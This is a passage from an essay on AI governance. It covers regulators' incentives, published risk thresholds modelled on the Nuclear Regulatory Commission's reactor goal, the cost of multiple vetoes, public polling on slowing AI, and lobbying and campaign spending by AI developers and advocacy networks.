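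A regulator's values may also differ from the public's. Officials have a reason to demand too much safety if they would lose their jobs over a disaster but get no credit for a cure that arrives early. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of China might demand too little. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes slowing AI development for fear of giving China an advantage. If his administration controlled the licences, it might approve systems that most Americans would reject.

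One remedy is for elected representatives to choose the risk threshold and for technical staff to estimate the risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a threshold for reactors in 1986, when it adopted the goal that accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. The commissioners were appointed, not elected, but they published the figure, so anyone could dispute it. An AI regulator could also publish a threshold, although its risk estimates would be much less reliable than those for reactors.

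Vetoes can also block good steps. A regulator that wrongly approves 16% of steps with a value of −1 would also wrongly reject about 16% of steps with a value of +1. If five such regulators judged independently and each had a veto, at least one would reject a +1 step 58% of the time. One well-informed regulator is therefore better than several independent ones with vetoes. A developer can improve its system and apply again after a mistaken rejection, but a mistaken approval may be permanent. This supports requiring stronger evidence for irreversible steps, much as Weitzman's rule requires a larger majority to raise a dangerous level than to lower it.

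Delay means more deaths among people alive today, as Bostrom's calculations show. But a developer who wants to launch early for their sake has to consider what they want. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. Respondents may not have thought about the possibility of living much longer, and people who are old or sick may feel differently from the average. A better survey would describe both the possible gains and the risks, then ask what chance of catastrophe people would accept.

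### Lobbying by developers

Developers can try to write their own values into the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. That is possible, but as with launch decisions, we can't infer the reason from the choice alone, because a company could also prefer weaker rules if it trusts its own safety work or doubts that the government would use its powers well.

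Other groups are pushing for stricter rules. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to exceed those standards.

Both sides fund election campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in August 2025, wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws. Its backers include Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main opponent is Public First, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Public First's founders are two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, who also spoke at Faggella's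 symposium. Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's advocacy arm in February 2026. Both networks spent money on the 2026 midterm elections, and Hashim and colleagues write that AI campaign spending will be far higher in 2028.

The donors to the two networks may disagree about how dangerous AI is, whether states or Congress should regulate it, or which rules would hurt their own companies most. It would be a mistake to treat the networks as the successionist and humanist parties, since Brockman and Sam Altman recently called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

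Lobbying is probably most effective on details that few voters follow. If a law stated the highest acceptable risk as a number, the public would notice an attempt to raise it from 1% to 5%. Far fewer people would notice a change to which tests count as evidence or which models the law covers, though either change could allow the same dangerous system to be released.
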